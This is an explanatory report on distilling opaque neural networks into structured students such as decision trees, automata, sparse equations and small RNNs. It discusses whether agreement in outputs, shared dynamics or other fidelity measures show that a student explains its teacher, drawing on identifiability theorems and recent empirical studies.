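# Distilling opaque models into structured ones: measures of fidelity beyond matching outputs

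## Teachers, students and what distillation is meant to explain

Knowledge distillation trains one machine learning model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Engineers mostly use it to get a small network that costs less to run than its large teacher. Researchers also use it to explain the teacher, an idea with roots in the late 1980s. They choose a student whose form people can analyse directly, such as a decision tree, a short set of equations or a small recurrent network (RNN, a network that carries an internal state from one time step to the next), and hope to learn from this structured student how the teacher works.

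A student is trained to match its teacher's outputs, but two models can produce the same outputs through different internal computations. Using the student to explain how the teacher works therefore requires either a measure of fidelity that compares the models' internal computations or an argument that matching outputs is enough.

### How a student learns from a teacher

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave distillation its name and usual form, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators. They observe that the probabilities a classifier assigns to wrong answers carry information that the correct label alone does not. Given a picture of a BMW, a good network assigns a tiny probability to "garbage truck", but still many times the probability it assigns to "carrot".

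A classifier's last layer computes one number zᵢ for each class, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. Raising it flattens the distribution and makes the small probabilities easier to see. In an example from *Distilling Word Embeddings* (2015), a teacher that assigns probabilities of (0.95, 0.04, 0.01) to three classes at temperature 1 assigns (0.64, 0.22, 0.14) at temperature 3.

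The student then minimises a weighted sum of two terms:

L = (1 − α) · H(y, q) + α · T² · KL(p ‖ q)

H(y, q) is the ordinary training loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the correct label at temperature 1. The other term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the teacher's softened probabilities p and the student's softened probabilities q, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ). The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The weight α sets how much the teacher counts. The gradients from softened targets shrink as 1/T², so the factor T² keeps the balance between the terms from changing with temperature.

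Suppose a student gives (0.95, 0.01, 0.04) where the teacher gives (0.95, 0.04, 0.01). The student has the right answer with the right confidence, but it has swapped the probabilities of the truck and the carrot. Its label term is 0.051, the same as the teacher's, so the label term does not penalize the swap. The KL term is 0.042 at temperature 1. At temperature 3 it is 0.038, which the factor T² = 9 raises to 0.34, about eight times the penalty at temperature 1.

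Hinton and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's outputs at a temperature of 20. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected one number, the student's bias against answering "3", the student classified 98.6% of the test 3s correctly. It had learned about 3s from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits.

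In the same paper, Hinton and colleagues propose defining knowledge as a learned mapping from input vectors to output vectors, regardless of the parameters that implement it. Knowledge in this sense can be moved between models with different structures. But the definition leaves out what happens between input and output, which is what an explanation is about.

### Distilling for cheapness and distilling for understanding

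The omission does little harm when the aim is a model that takes less computation to run. Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization*, used a language model with 8 billion parameters to teach students of 0.5, 1.5 and 4 billion. They put 90% of the weight on the KL term and 10% on the true next token. They ran the teacher over the training text once, stored its 256 highest probabilities at each position, and reused them for all three students. The whole family took less than 12% of the computation used for the teacher. Benchmark scores are a reasonable test of such students, although Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, points out that a student can match its teacher on one observable and differ on others.

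Distillation for understanding goes back to rule extraction, the attempt to turn a trained network into rules that a person can follow. According to the review *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023), this research began in the late 1980s, and a 1995 taxonomy set the criteria researchers use to judge the rules: accuracy (agreement with the truth), fidelity (agreement with the network), consistency and comprehensibility.

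Towell and Shavlik had already used "fidelity" in this sense in *Extracting refined rules from knowledge-based neural networks* (1993), to mean the ability of extracted rules to mimic a network's behaviour. Their networks classified stretches of DNA, and their algorithm rewrote each unit as a rule of the form "at least 2 of these 4 conditions hold". They thought fidelity mattered when the rules were used to explain the network or to transfer its knowledge elsewhere. In the task of finding splice junctions (the boundaries of the segments that cells cut out when they make proteins), the rules agreed with the network on 93% of the training examples, including 95% of those the network got right but only 31% of those it got wrong. The 31% figure is more useful for understanding this particular network, since any accurate model would agree with it on most of the cases it gets right.

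Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, replaced rules with a decision tree. Their algorithm, TREPAN, uses only the network's outputs and never examines its hidden units. It generates new inputs wherever the tree needs more data, labels them with the network's classifications, and grows the tree to at most 15 internal nodes. On four datasets, the trees agreed with their networks on 86% to 96% of test examples. Even so, *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019) draws the natural inference that higher fidelity of this kind makes conclusions drawn from the tree more reliable. The later debate questions this inference.

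Some researchers use a network only to obtain a readable model that will replace it. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?* distinguishes this aim from explaining the network. A replacement should be judged by its accuracy, so a student that corrects its teacher's mistakes is an improvement, but as an explanation of the network the same student fails on the inputs where it makes those corrections.

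Fidelity kept its meaning in deep learning. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measure it by how often teacher and student give the same top answer and by the average KL divergence between their predictions. Both are measures of output fidelity, and even that is hard to achieve. They reached over 99% agreement with a small digit classifier and plenty of extra images. They fell far short of that with a larger image classifier, a ResNet-56, although the student had the same architecture as the teacher and so could have matched it perfectly.

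A gain in accuracy does not show that the student copied anything from its teacher. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained over 4,000 models and included a control that replaced the teacher with a uniform distribution. That control often produced the largest gains in accuracy. When students resembled their real teachers more than the controls did, the difference was often marginal.

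### States, attractors and time constants

Much of the current interest in structured students comes from neuroscience, where the teacher is a model of activity that unfolds over time. The vocabulary for such models is that of dynamical systems, and one small example covers most of it. Take two units that excite each other, with activities x₁ and x₂ and time in seconds:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 0.8x₂

dx₂/dt = 0.8x₁ − x₂

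The state is the pair (x₁, x₂), which is all we need to work out what happens next. A trajectory is the path the state follows from a given start. At (0, 0) both rates of change are zero, so a state there doesn't change, and (0, 0) is called a fixed point. It is also an attractor, because nearby states move towards it.

Adding the two equations shows that the sum x₁ + x₂ changes at −0.2 times its value, and subtracting them shows that the difference x₁ − x₂ changes at −1.8 times its value. These rates are the system's eigenvalues, and each has a direction along which the state shrinks or grows without turning. The time constant is the time a quantity takes to fall to about 37% of its starting value. For a negative eigenvalue, it is one divided by the eigenvalue's size, which gives 5 seconds for the sum and 0.56 seconds for the difference. A state that starts at (1, 0) is near (0.35, 0.32)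 after two seconds, when the difference has almost gone and the two activities fade together.

Either unit alone would have a time constant of 1 second, and the coupling lengthens it to 5 seconds. If the coupling rises from 0.8 to 1, the larger eigenvalue becomes zero. Every state with x₁ = x₂ is then a fixed point, so the pair can hold a value indefinitely, like a simple memory. Above 1, activity grows without limit. Eigenvalues can also be complex numbers, in which case the system oscillates. Nonlinear systems may have many fixed points, but close to most of them they behave roughly like a linear system, so an analyst can find the fixed points and compute the eigenvalues at each.

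### What different students let a person read off

Park, de Polavieja and colleagues (2026), in *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience*, argue that the choice of student determines what kind of scientific knowledge distillation produces. Their most symbolic option is SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), which Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015) introduced in *Discovering governing equations from data*. The method takes measurements of a system's variables and their rates of change over time. It then builds a library of candidate terms, such as x₁, x₂, x₁² and x₁x₂, and looks for the fewest terms whose weighted sum reproduces the rates. With a library of six terms, the two-unit system above has twelve possible coefficients, and a successful fit would set eight to zero and return the four that appear in the equations. A person can then read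 off which variables influence which, with what sign and how strongly. *A Robust SINDy Autoencoder for Noisy Dynamical System Identification* (2026) stresses the method's central assumption that the dynamics are sparse in the chosen library. If the library lacks the right term, or the true law needs forty terms, the short equation is misleading.

General nonlinear differential equations and ordinary RNNs can represent far more, but nobody can understand them by inspection. Researchers can still analyse them by searching for fixed points, linearising around them and mapping where different starting states lead. Neuroscientists analysed RNNs this way long before they called it distillation.

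Other students have a restricted form that makes them easier to analyze. A switching linear system consists of several linear systems and a rule for switching between them. Each system, or regime, has its own eigenvalues and time constants, and the model also shows when the regime changes, for instance when an animal stops waiting and starts to move. A low-rank RNN restricts the table of connections between units, which has a million entries in a network of 1,000 units. At rank one, all recurrent influence passes through a single shared number. One list of 1,000 weights gives each unit's contribution to that number, and a second list gives the number's effect on each unit. At rank two there are two such numbers, so a person can plot the network's recurrent dynamics on a plane.

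Trees and automata suit discrete problems. A decision tree shows the tests behind each classification, in order, but retains nothing from one input to the next. A finite automaton retains information in its current state. It has a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and input symbol. Two states are enough to track whether a string has contained an even or odd number of 1s, and the table shows what the automaton retains about the past and which symbols change it.

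### From a predictive model to a structured one

Park and colleagues place these students in a larger programme in a Perspective first released in April 2026. The programme models brains as controllers in a continuous loop with body and environment, hence the term "neurocybernetic". The proposed route has three stages. First, a large predictive model, typically a Transformer (the architecture behind today's language models), learns to fill in masked portions of recordings of sensory input, behaviour and neural activity. Second, this model becomes the teacher of a state-space model, which consists of a hidden state, a rule for how the state evolves, and a rule for how the state produces the observed data. The student also has to act in a simulated environment, where its actions change what it senses next. Third, a further distillation adds anatomical structure, such as modules that resemble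 brain areas or cell types.

Park and colleagues argue for distilling a structured model from a teacher, rather than fitting it to the data directly, because a small structured model may be able to represent a good solution and still learn a poor one. They hold that this gap between what a model can express and what training can find is wider for smaller and more structured models. RNNs are their main case. Training an RNN means passing error signals back through every time step, which takes a lot of computation, and the signals tend to vanish or explode. Transformers avoid the problem because they carry no hidden state forward, so a transformer can be trained on the data first and the RNN can then learn from it.

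The classic evidence for this argument is in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2014). On a speech-recognition task, a network with one very wide nonlinear hidden layer had an error rate of 23.6% when it learned from the labels. When it learned to mimic an ensemble of nine deep convolutional networks on the same recordings, its error rate fell to 20.0%, close to the 19.5% of a single deep convolutional network. The wide network could therefore represent the better solution, but training on the labels had not found it. This is good support for the claim about trainability. It is also a problem for the hope that a student will explain its teacher, because this student came close to a deep network's performance without the depth, so its layers cannot correspond one to one with its teachers'.

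Park and colleagues list defining "fidelity criteria that go beyond output accuracy" as an open challenge. They say such criteria should help to extract dynamical structure, causal relationships and modular organisation, which may be "only implicit and incomplete in the teacher". A teacher can learn to predict recordings without containing the brain's mechanism, and a student could copy that teacher perfectly and still be wrong about the brain. The programme is a proposal, and they say that no existing approach yet delivers it.

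### Four views of what a student must share

The three targets, together with plain agreement in outputs, give four views of when a structured student explains its teacher. The two-unit system can show how a student might satisfy one view but not another. In this example, the system is the teacher, and its output is the sum x₁ + x₂. The student is a single variable s that starts at the same sum and follows ds/dt = −0.2s, and its output is s.

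If matching outputs is enough, this student is ideal, because it is simpler than the teacher and matches it exactly from every starting state and at every moment.

Dynamical fidelity requires the student's state to change by the same rule as the teacher's, up to a relabelling of states. The student has the slow decay of 5 seconds, but nothing in it corresponds to the fast decay of the difference between the units. Relabelling can't supply the missing decay, because the student's states form a line and the teacher's form a plane.

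Causal fidelity concerns the effects of intervening on a model's internal variables. When an experimenter holds x₁ at zero in the teacher, the remaining activity fades with a time constant of 1 second instead of 5. The student can't be used to predict this change because no part of it corresponds to x₁.

A student has modular fidelity if it divides the work the way the teacher does. There is little to divide between two units that do the same job, but a model of a whole brain might have one part that processes vision and another that controls movement. On this view, a student that merged these parts or divided the work differently would misdescribe the teacher, even if all its predictions were correct.

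## The view that agreement in outputs is enough

If a student gave the same output as its teacher for every possible input, including inputs that nobody would ever collect, a researcher could use the student's simpler form to answer any question about the teacher's behaviour, including counterfactual ones. For example, to find out whether a loan-screening model would have approved an applicant if their income had been higher, an analyst could raise the income in the input and compute the student's output.

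On this view, whatever is left out by a student that matches the teacher's outputs makes no difference to behaviour. For instance, the single-variable student of the two-unit system omits only the difference x₁ − x₂, which never affects the teacher's output.

The argument depends on the student agreeing with its teacher on every input. A student that agrees with its teacher on a test set can be used to predict the teacher's outputs on similar inputs, but it may reach the same answers from different cues.

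### When outputs determine the weights

For some kinds of network, full knowledge of the outputs also reveals what is inside. Albertini and Sontag (1993), in *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form*, proved this for recurrent networks of the form

dx/dt = −x + σ(Ax + Bu)

y = Cx

Here x lists the activities of the units, u is the input signal and y is the output. The matrix A holds the weights between units, B the weights from the inputs and C the weights to the outputs. The activation function σ, often tanh, acts on each unit separately. The network starts with all activities at zero, and an experimenter can feed in any input signal and record the output.

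If two such networks give the same output for every input signal, they have the same number of units and the same weights, except that the units may be in a different order. If σ is odd, meaning σ(−v) = −σ(v), a unit may also have the opposite sign on all its incoming and outgoing weights, because the two flips cancel.

A single unit without feedback shows why this works. Take dx/dt = σ(bu) and y = cx, and compare a unit with weights (b, c) to one with weights (b′, c′). They behave identically only if cσ(bu) = c′σ(b′u) for every constant input u. When σ is tanh and u is small, tanh(bu) is approximately bu − (bu)³/3. Equating the terms in u gives cb = c′b′, and equating those in u³ gives cb³ = c′b′³. If the weights are nonzero, dividing the second equation by the first gives b² = b′², so the units are identical or differ only in sign.

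With a linear σ there would be no cubic term. Only the product cb would matter, so units with weights (1, 2) and (2, 1) would produce the same outputs. With tanh and a constant input of 1, the output of the (1, 2) unit rises at a rate of 2·tanh(1), about 1.52, and that of the (2, 1) unit at tanh(2), about 0.96. In a linear network of any size, infinitely many sets of weights produce the same outputs, because any invertible change of variables leaves the outputs unchanged. In the nonlinear case the number is finite. In *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks*, Albertini and Sontag extended the result to networks that update in steps and counted 2ⁿ·n! equivalent versions for n units, which is 8 for two units and 384 for four.

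For the continuous-time theorem to apply, σ must be smooth near zero, with σ(0) = 0, σ′(0) ≠ 0, σ″(0) = 0 and some higher derivative that is nonzero at zero. Tanh meets these conditions, but ReLU doesn't, because it sets negative values to zero and so has a corner at zero. The weights must also avoid certain exceptional values. For example, if a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights could be anything without changing the network's output. The exceptional values are the zeros of a finite number of polynomials, so weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution avoid them with probability 1.

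Fefferman (1994), in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*, proved a counterpart for feedforward networks, in which signals pass once through a series of layers and no state carries over. The networks use the activation function tanh(x/2) and can have any number of layers. Perfect knowledge of a network's outputs determines the number of layers, the number of units in each, and all the weights and thresholds (the constants added to each unit's input). Networks with the same outputs can differ only by reordering the units within a hidden layer or by flipping the signs of a hidden unit's threshold and all the weights into and out of it.

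Here too there are conditions. No weight may be zero, and the thresholds within a layer must be nonzero and differ in absolute value. The weights from one unit to two different units in the next layer must also not be in certain simple ratios. Fefferman and Markel, in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, give examples of what goes wrong otherwise. If all the weights are zero, the output is constant, so the architecture cannot be inferred from it. If two hidden units have the same incoming weights and the same threshold, they compute the same value, and only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the next layer.

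Their proof extends the output function to complex inputs. The function tanh(x/2) becomes infinite at odd multiples of πi, so each first-layer unit has an evenly spaced row of these infinite points, called poles. Second-layer poles cluster around each first-layer pole, and third-layer poles cluster around those of the second layer. The number of levels of clustering gives the depth of the network, and the spacing of the poles gives the weights up to sign. The proof uses exact knowledge of the output function, which no finite set of test inputs provides.

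These theorems are the best support the view has, but they also imply that a smaller student that meets their conditions can't match its teacher exactly. Suppose the teacher has 20 tanh units, the student has 2, and both satisfy the conditions. They can't agree on every input, because two networks that did would have the same number of units. A student of this type that matches its teacher exactly is the teacher with its units relabelled, so it is no easier to read. A smaller one can only match approximately, and the theorems don't imply that networks with close outputs have close weights. Trained networks can behave almost alike while differing a great deal inside.

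The theorems also compare networks of the same general form. Albertini and Sontag relax this restriction slightly by showing that the outputs essentially determine the activation function too. But a decision tree or an automaton isn't a network of this form, so agreement between a tree and a network has no such implication.

### Machines with more states than they need

The outputs of a finite automaton do not fully determine its internal structure. One example is a two-state machine that reports, after each symbol, whether the string so far has contained an even or an odd number of 1s. A 1 switches the machine between its states, "even" and "odd", and a 0 leaves the state unchanged.

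Another machine computes the same parity with four states by counting the 1s modulo 4. It starts in state 0, and each 1 moves it to the next state, from 0 to 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 0. It outputs "even" in states 0 and 2 and "odd" in states 1 and 3. On the string 1101 it passes through states 1, 2, 2 and 3 and outputs odd, even, even, odd, just as the two-state machine does. The two machines give the same outputs on every string.

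By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a standard result of automata theory from the 1950s, a machine's outputs determine the smallest machine with the same behaviour, apart from the names of its states. Two states are equivalent if every sequence of future inputs gives the same outputs from both, and merging all the equivalent states produces this smallest machine. In the four-state machine, states 0 and 2 are equivalent because after k more 1s their counts are k and k + 2, which are either both even or both odd. States 1 and 3 are equivalent for the same reason. States 0 and 1 already give different outputs, so they stay separate. Merging each equivalent pair therefore gives the two-state machine.

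A researcher who works only from outputs can therefore recover the minimal machine, but can't tell whether the teacher runs that machine or a larger one. Looking inside the four-state machine would show that it also tracks whether the number of 1s is a multiple of 4. The difference would matter if the machine were damaged. If the four-state machine could not leave state 3, its first error would come at the fourth 1, whereas a two-state machine that could not leave "odd" would make its first error at the second. Matching outputs doesn't support predictions like these, because they concern changes to internal values.

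This problem doesn't arise in the theorems about neural networks because they exclude such redundancy. Control theorists call a system observable if, for any two different starting states, some input signal leads to different outputs. In *Uniqueness of Weights for Recurrent Nets*, Albertini and Sontag extend their result to networks that start in any state, provided the networks are observable, and show that uniqueness fails without this condition. A network with two states that no input can distinguish behaves identically from both, although no reordering of units or flipping of signs turns one state into the other. The four-state machine isn't observable, and neither is the two-unit system, since its starting states (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the same sum at every step.

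### Strategies read from tiny networks

Researchers sometimes want the minimal machine. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) studies how animals and people learn from rewards. In the simplest of its six tasks, the subject chooses repeatedly between two actions, one of which is rewarded more often, and the better action changes without warning. Psychologists usually describe these choices with handmade models. Reinforcement-learning models keep a value for each action and adjust it after each outcome, and Bayesian models keep a probability that each action is currently the better one.

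Ji-An and colleagues instead fitted RNNs, often with only one to four units, to each subject's choices. In the animal tasks, these networks predicted choices better than every handmade model with the same number of changing variables. But they needed between 500 and 3,000 trials per subject to outperform the handmade models, and the human participants had done only 150 to 200.

Distillation let Ji-An and colleagues train tiny networks with less data from each subject. They first trained a large teacher on the choices of all the subjects in a task, with each choice labelled by subject. They then trained a tiny student on one subject's trials to match the teacher's probabilities. A recorded choice is only left or right, but the teacher's probability also reflects how other subjects behaved, so the student has more to learn from. In the most complicated animal task, students needed 350 trials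 per subject to outperform the best handmade model of the same dimension, while tiny networks trained without a teacher needed 3,000.

A one-unit network is small enough that a single plot can show its whole strategy. Its state amounts to a preference, L = ln(P(A₁)/P(A₂)), where P(A₁) and P(A₂) are the probabilities of choosing each action. The plot shows how L changes after each kind of outcome, depending on its current value. After an unrewarded choice, a reinforcement-learning model moves towards indifference, while a Bayesian model shifts its preference to the other action as if that action had been rewarded. The network fitted to one monkey moved towards indifference, but it also had features that none of the handmade models had, such as a learning rate that varied with the strength of the preference.

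A two-unit network fitted to a monkey's choices revealed another rule. When an action went unrewarded, its value drifted towards the value of the other action, rather than towards zero as in the usual models of forgetting. Ji-An and colleagues added this rule to an ordinary reinforcement-learning model, which then outperformed the versions with conventional forgetting and nearly matched the network.

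The monkey networks learned directly from choices, but the findings about people came from distilled students. In a task with three options, the outcome of a choice changed people's preferences for all three, though differently for the chosen option and the others. In a task with four options whose rewards drifted over time, a reward sometimes lowered the value of the options not chosen. Adding these effects to the handmade models improved those models' predictions as well.

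This is a good case for judging a student by its outputs, because the researchers used the teacher to pool data and weren't trying to understand it. The teacher therefore doesn't need to work internally like a monkey or a person. The student should be judged by how well it predicts choices that neither network saw in training. Ji-An and colleagues also checked that choices contain enough information to recover a strategy of this sort. They fitted tiny networks to choices simulated by reinforcement-learning and Bayesian agents. The networks predicted as well as the models that had generated the data, and the best network had the same number of variables as the true model.

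Fine detail in the outputs can also distinguish strategies that look alike in a summary. Earlier researchers had trained an artificial agent on a two-stage task and measured how often it repeated a choice after each kind of outcome. They concluded that it planned with a model of how its actions led to the next stage. Ji-An and colleagues trained an agent of the same kind and plotted how its preference changed on each trial. The plot looked like the one for Bayesian inference with a single variable and unlike those for the planning models.

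The strategies still describe behaviour. Ji-An and colleagues define the dimensionality of behaviour as the smallest number of functions of the past needed to predict future choices as well as possible. This is similar to merging states that no future input distinguishes. They found that one or two such functions were enough for most animals in the simpler tasks, but an animal whose choices depend on two numbers may well keep track of much more.

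### How closely students match their teachers

The view also depends on students agreeing with their teachers, and Stanton and colleagues found in 2021 that many don't. Mason-Williams and colleagues have since added controls to measure how much of the agreement comes from the teacher.

They gave the student the teacher's architecture and initial weights. For comparison, they trained an ordinary network from the same initial weights on the same data in a different order. This network received nothing from the teacher during training, so its agreement with the teacher measures how much two networks agree just because they learned the same task. The other control used a uniform distribution in place of the teacher. The distilled students gave the teacher 90% of the weight in training, while the uniform control gave the uniform distribution 10%. The table gives the share of test inputs on which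 each network's top answer differed from the teacher's.

| Task | Ordinary network | Distilled student | Uniform control |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 4.5% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Small photographs (TinyImageNet) | 15.3% | 15.1% | 19.0% |
| The same, teacher trained on distorted images | 19.6% | 13.6% | 19.5% |
| Spoken commands | 14.4% | 11.4% | 12.5% |

On house numbers, the student agreed with its teacher on 95.8% of inputs, while the ordinary network, which had no contact with the teacher, agreed on 95.5%. Because a version of the uniform control also had the best accuracy in all four settings, Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that distillation acts mostly as a data-dependent regulariser, meaning that it improves the student more by discouraging overconfident answers than by passing on what the teacher has learned.

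The teacher had more influence on the student when it fitted its training data less closely. The teacher trained on ordinary photographs classified 99.98% of its training images correctly, with almost complete confidence. Its outputs were nearly the same as the labels, so a student that matched them learned little about this particular teacher. The teacher trained on distorted images classified 84% of its training images correctly. Its outputs contained more information specific to that teacher, and disagreement fell by 6 percentage points.

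Much of what the student then copied was the teacher's mistakes. On the images this teacher got wrong, agreement rose about 12 points above the best control, far more than on the images it got right. Mason-Williams and colleagues treat this as a safety problem, and it is one for anyone who deploys the student. But it is encouraging for using the student to explain the teacher, because shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared correct answers. Part of the asymmetry is probably because two accurate networks already agree on most of the inputs the teacher gets right, so agreement there had less room to rise.

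### Changing the input on purpose

If ordinary test inputs can't show whether two models rely on the same cues, a researcher can construct inputs that do. Wu, Lubana and colleagues, in *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, build a definition of mechanism on this idea. They treat each input as the product of a list of underlying features z, such as the shape of an object and the background behind it, and write g(z) for the resulting image. Let I be some subset of the features. A model f uses mechanism I on this input if

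f(g(z′)) = f(g(z)) for every z′ that agrees with z on the features in I

A model uses shape if its answer stays the same whenever the shape does, however the background changes. Any larger set of features that includes shape also meets this condition, so the informative set is the smallest one that does. A student has inherited the teacher's knowledge if both give the same outputs under all such changes. This definition is a stricter version of agreement in outputs and, by design, it doesn't cover how either model computes its answer.

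To control the features, Wu and colleagues made composite images that contained up to three cues to the correct label: an ordinary photograph, a picture of clothing, and a box of random pixels whose position indicated the label. They trained teachers and students on every combination of cues, 49 pairings in all, and tested each student on every combination. The students had the same architecture as the teachers and learned only from the teachers' outputs.

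With ordinary distillation, the students relied mainly on the simplest cue. When the box was present in both the teacher's data and the student's, the student learned to use it with almost 100% accuracy and made little use of the photograph. The teachers had the same bias, so the students were faithful in this respect. But a student could also learn a cue that its teacher had never seen. If the teacher relied on the box, and the student's images contained both the box and a matching item of clothing, the student could learn to answer from the clothing. It then gave the teacher's answers for a different reason, and the difference appeared only when Wu and colleagues tested it on images without the box.

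They tried two remedies. Jacobian matching adds a penalty for differences between the models' derivatives:

‖J_S(x) − J_T(x)‖²

J_T(x) is the table of derivatives of the teacher's outputs with respect to each part of the input x, and J_S(x) is the student's. If a small change to the box would alter the teacher's answer and a small change to the clothing wouldn't, the student should respond in the same way. The penalty thus extends agreement from each training image to images very close to it. On the composite images it had a subtle effect, making students less likely to learn cues that appeared only in their own data and more likely to match cues the teacher had learned. The KL divergence between teacher and student fell when the two had trained on the same combination of cues but rose when the combinations differed.

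Jacobian matching helped more in a task with strings of bits. The teacher had learned a hard rule, the parity of a group of bits picked out by other bits in the string. In the student's data, an easy cue often gave the same answer. Jacobian matching sped up the learning of the hard rule if some examples lacked the cue. When every example had the cue, students never learned the rule.

The other remedy, contrastive distillation, compares the two models' features in the layer just before the output. During training, a small additional network classifies whether a pair of feature lists, one from each model, came from the same image. The student learns to make this classification easy, so its features come to carry the same information as the teacher's. Contrastive distillation gave the lowest KL divergence in every combination that Wu and colleagues tested, and it strongly suppressed the box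 unless the box was in both sets of training data. It was also slow to train and lowered accuracy by around 40%, though they expect longer training to reduce this drop.

Wu and colleagues classify contrastive distillation as a method that uses only inputs and outputs, but it compares internal features. The closest agreement in outputs therefore came from a method that used the internal features of both models. Wu and colleagues caution that their results depend on the datasets and shouldn't be generalized.

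In *MCD*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) bring tests on inputs into the training of much larger models that take images and text. The prompt contains a few worked examples, each with an image, a question and an answer, followed by a new image and question. A small model may guess the answer from the wording alone, whereas a large one uses the examples. Ordinary distillation doesn't penalise guessing if the guess matches the teacher's answer.

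The method uses the teacher's gradients to rank the pieces of the prompt by how much they support the teacher's answer, and selects a fixed fraction of them as evidence. It then tests this selection by giving the teacher two altered prompts. The first keeps the evidence and replaces everything else with matching pieces from another prompt, and the second replaces the evidence and keeps the rest. If the selection is right, the teacher's prediction should stay the same on the first prompt and change on the second. Li and colleagues keep the training examples that pass this test most clearly.

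The student then learns to give the teacher's original prediction from the evidence alone, and to change its prediction as the teacher does when the evidence disappears. The penalty for a mismatch in the change is

¼ Σ |Δ_T − Δ_S|

where Δ is a model's probabilities on the full prompt minus its probabilities without the evidence, and the sum runs over the possible outputs. Suppose there are two possible answers, and teacher and student both give the correct one a probability of 0.9. Without the evidence, the teacher drops to 0.3 and the student only to 0.85. Ordinary distillation has nothing to correct on the original prompt. But the teacher's probability fell by 0.6 and the student's by 0.05, so the penalty is 0.275, out of a maximum of 1.

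Across three families of models and seven benchmarks, the method improved the students' scores by 7.23 points on average, 4.68 points more than ordinary distillation did. These gains are in accuracy, which can rise without any knowledge passing from teacher to student, as the uniform control of Mason-Williams and colleagues showed. Li and colleagues also trained only on prompts that the teacher answered correctly. That is reasonable if the aim is a better small model, but it leaves out the teacher's mistakes, where copying is easiest to distinguish from independent competence.

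## The view that the student must share the teacher's dynamics

Some networks compute by changing their state over time. On this view, the computation is the rule governing those changes, so a student explains its teacher only if it follows the same rule.

Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2026), in *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit*, illustrate the idea with a memory that stores one bit. Its input is a series of positive and negative pulses, and its output should always be the sign of the latest pulse. It can be built with two stable fixed points, one for each sign, and an unstable fixed point between them. A strong pulse pushes the state past the unstable point, and it settles at the other stable point. After a weak pulse, the state returns to where it was. A student could match these outputs on strong pulses by storing every pulse in a list and looking up the last entry. But this student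 would treat weak pulses like strong ones, and nothing in it would correspond to the fixed points.

A student with the right rule should also be useful beyond its training data. Durstewitz, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a simulated neuron that fires in bursts until a slowly drifting parameter switches it to steady spiking. A small recurrent network trained only on data from before the switch predicted the change.

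### When two rules count as the same

The student's states don't have to be the same numbers as the teacher's. Let f be the rule that takes the teacher's state x to its next state, let g be the student's rule, and let h be a relabelling that assigns a student state to each teacher state. The rules match if

h(f(x)) = g(h(x)) for every state x

The left side runs the teacher for one step and then relabels the state with h, while the right side relabels first and then runs the student for one step. If the two sides are always equal, h maps every trajectory of the teacher to a trajectory of the student. When h is also continuous and has a continuous inverse, the two systems are topologically conjugate. *Beyond DSA* (Godara, Tay and Mattar, 2026) treats conjugacy as the precise meaning of "same computation".

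The teacher f(x) = x/2 and the student g(y) = y/8 are conjugate under h(x) = x³, because h(f(x)) and g(h(x)) both equal x³/8. But starting from 1, the teacher goes to 0.5 and then 0.25, while the student goes to 0.125 and then 0.016. The student decays three times as fast, with a time constant of 0.48 steps instead of 1.44, so reading the teacher's time constant off this student would give the wrong answer.

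Smooth conjugacy rules this out by requiring h and its inverse to have derivatives everywhere. Differentiating both sides of the matching condition at the fixed point 0 gives

h′(0) · f′(0) = g′(0) · h′(0)

If h′(0) isn't zero, it cancels, so f′(0) must equal g′(0). The argument doesn't apply to the cube, because its slope at 0 is zero and its inverse, the cube root, therefore has infinite slope there. With several variables, the same argument shows that smooth conjugacy preserves all the eigenvalues at every fixed point, and therefore the time constants.

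Topological conjugacy preserves the number of fixed points, whether each one attracts nearby states, and the period of any oscillation. It preserves little about how a state approaches rest. By a standard result, any two linear systems in the plane whose activity always dies away are topologically conjugate, so the two-unit system from the start of this report is conjugate to one that spirals into zero. Some researchers require only topological equivalence, which is weaker still. *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2026) explains that conjugacy also requires the two systems to have the same timing. An oscillator with a period of one second is therefore equivalent to one with a period of two seconds, but not conjugate to it.

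Which notion to use depends on the student's purpose. Topological conjugacy may be enough to learn how many memories a network can hold, but learning how long it holds them requires smooth conjugacy. The distinction matters in practice because Duran Urriago (2025), in *A Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark extended to Neural ODE Models of Perceptual Decision-Making*, found that models could fit a teacher's simulated activity without keeping its characteristic timescales.

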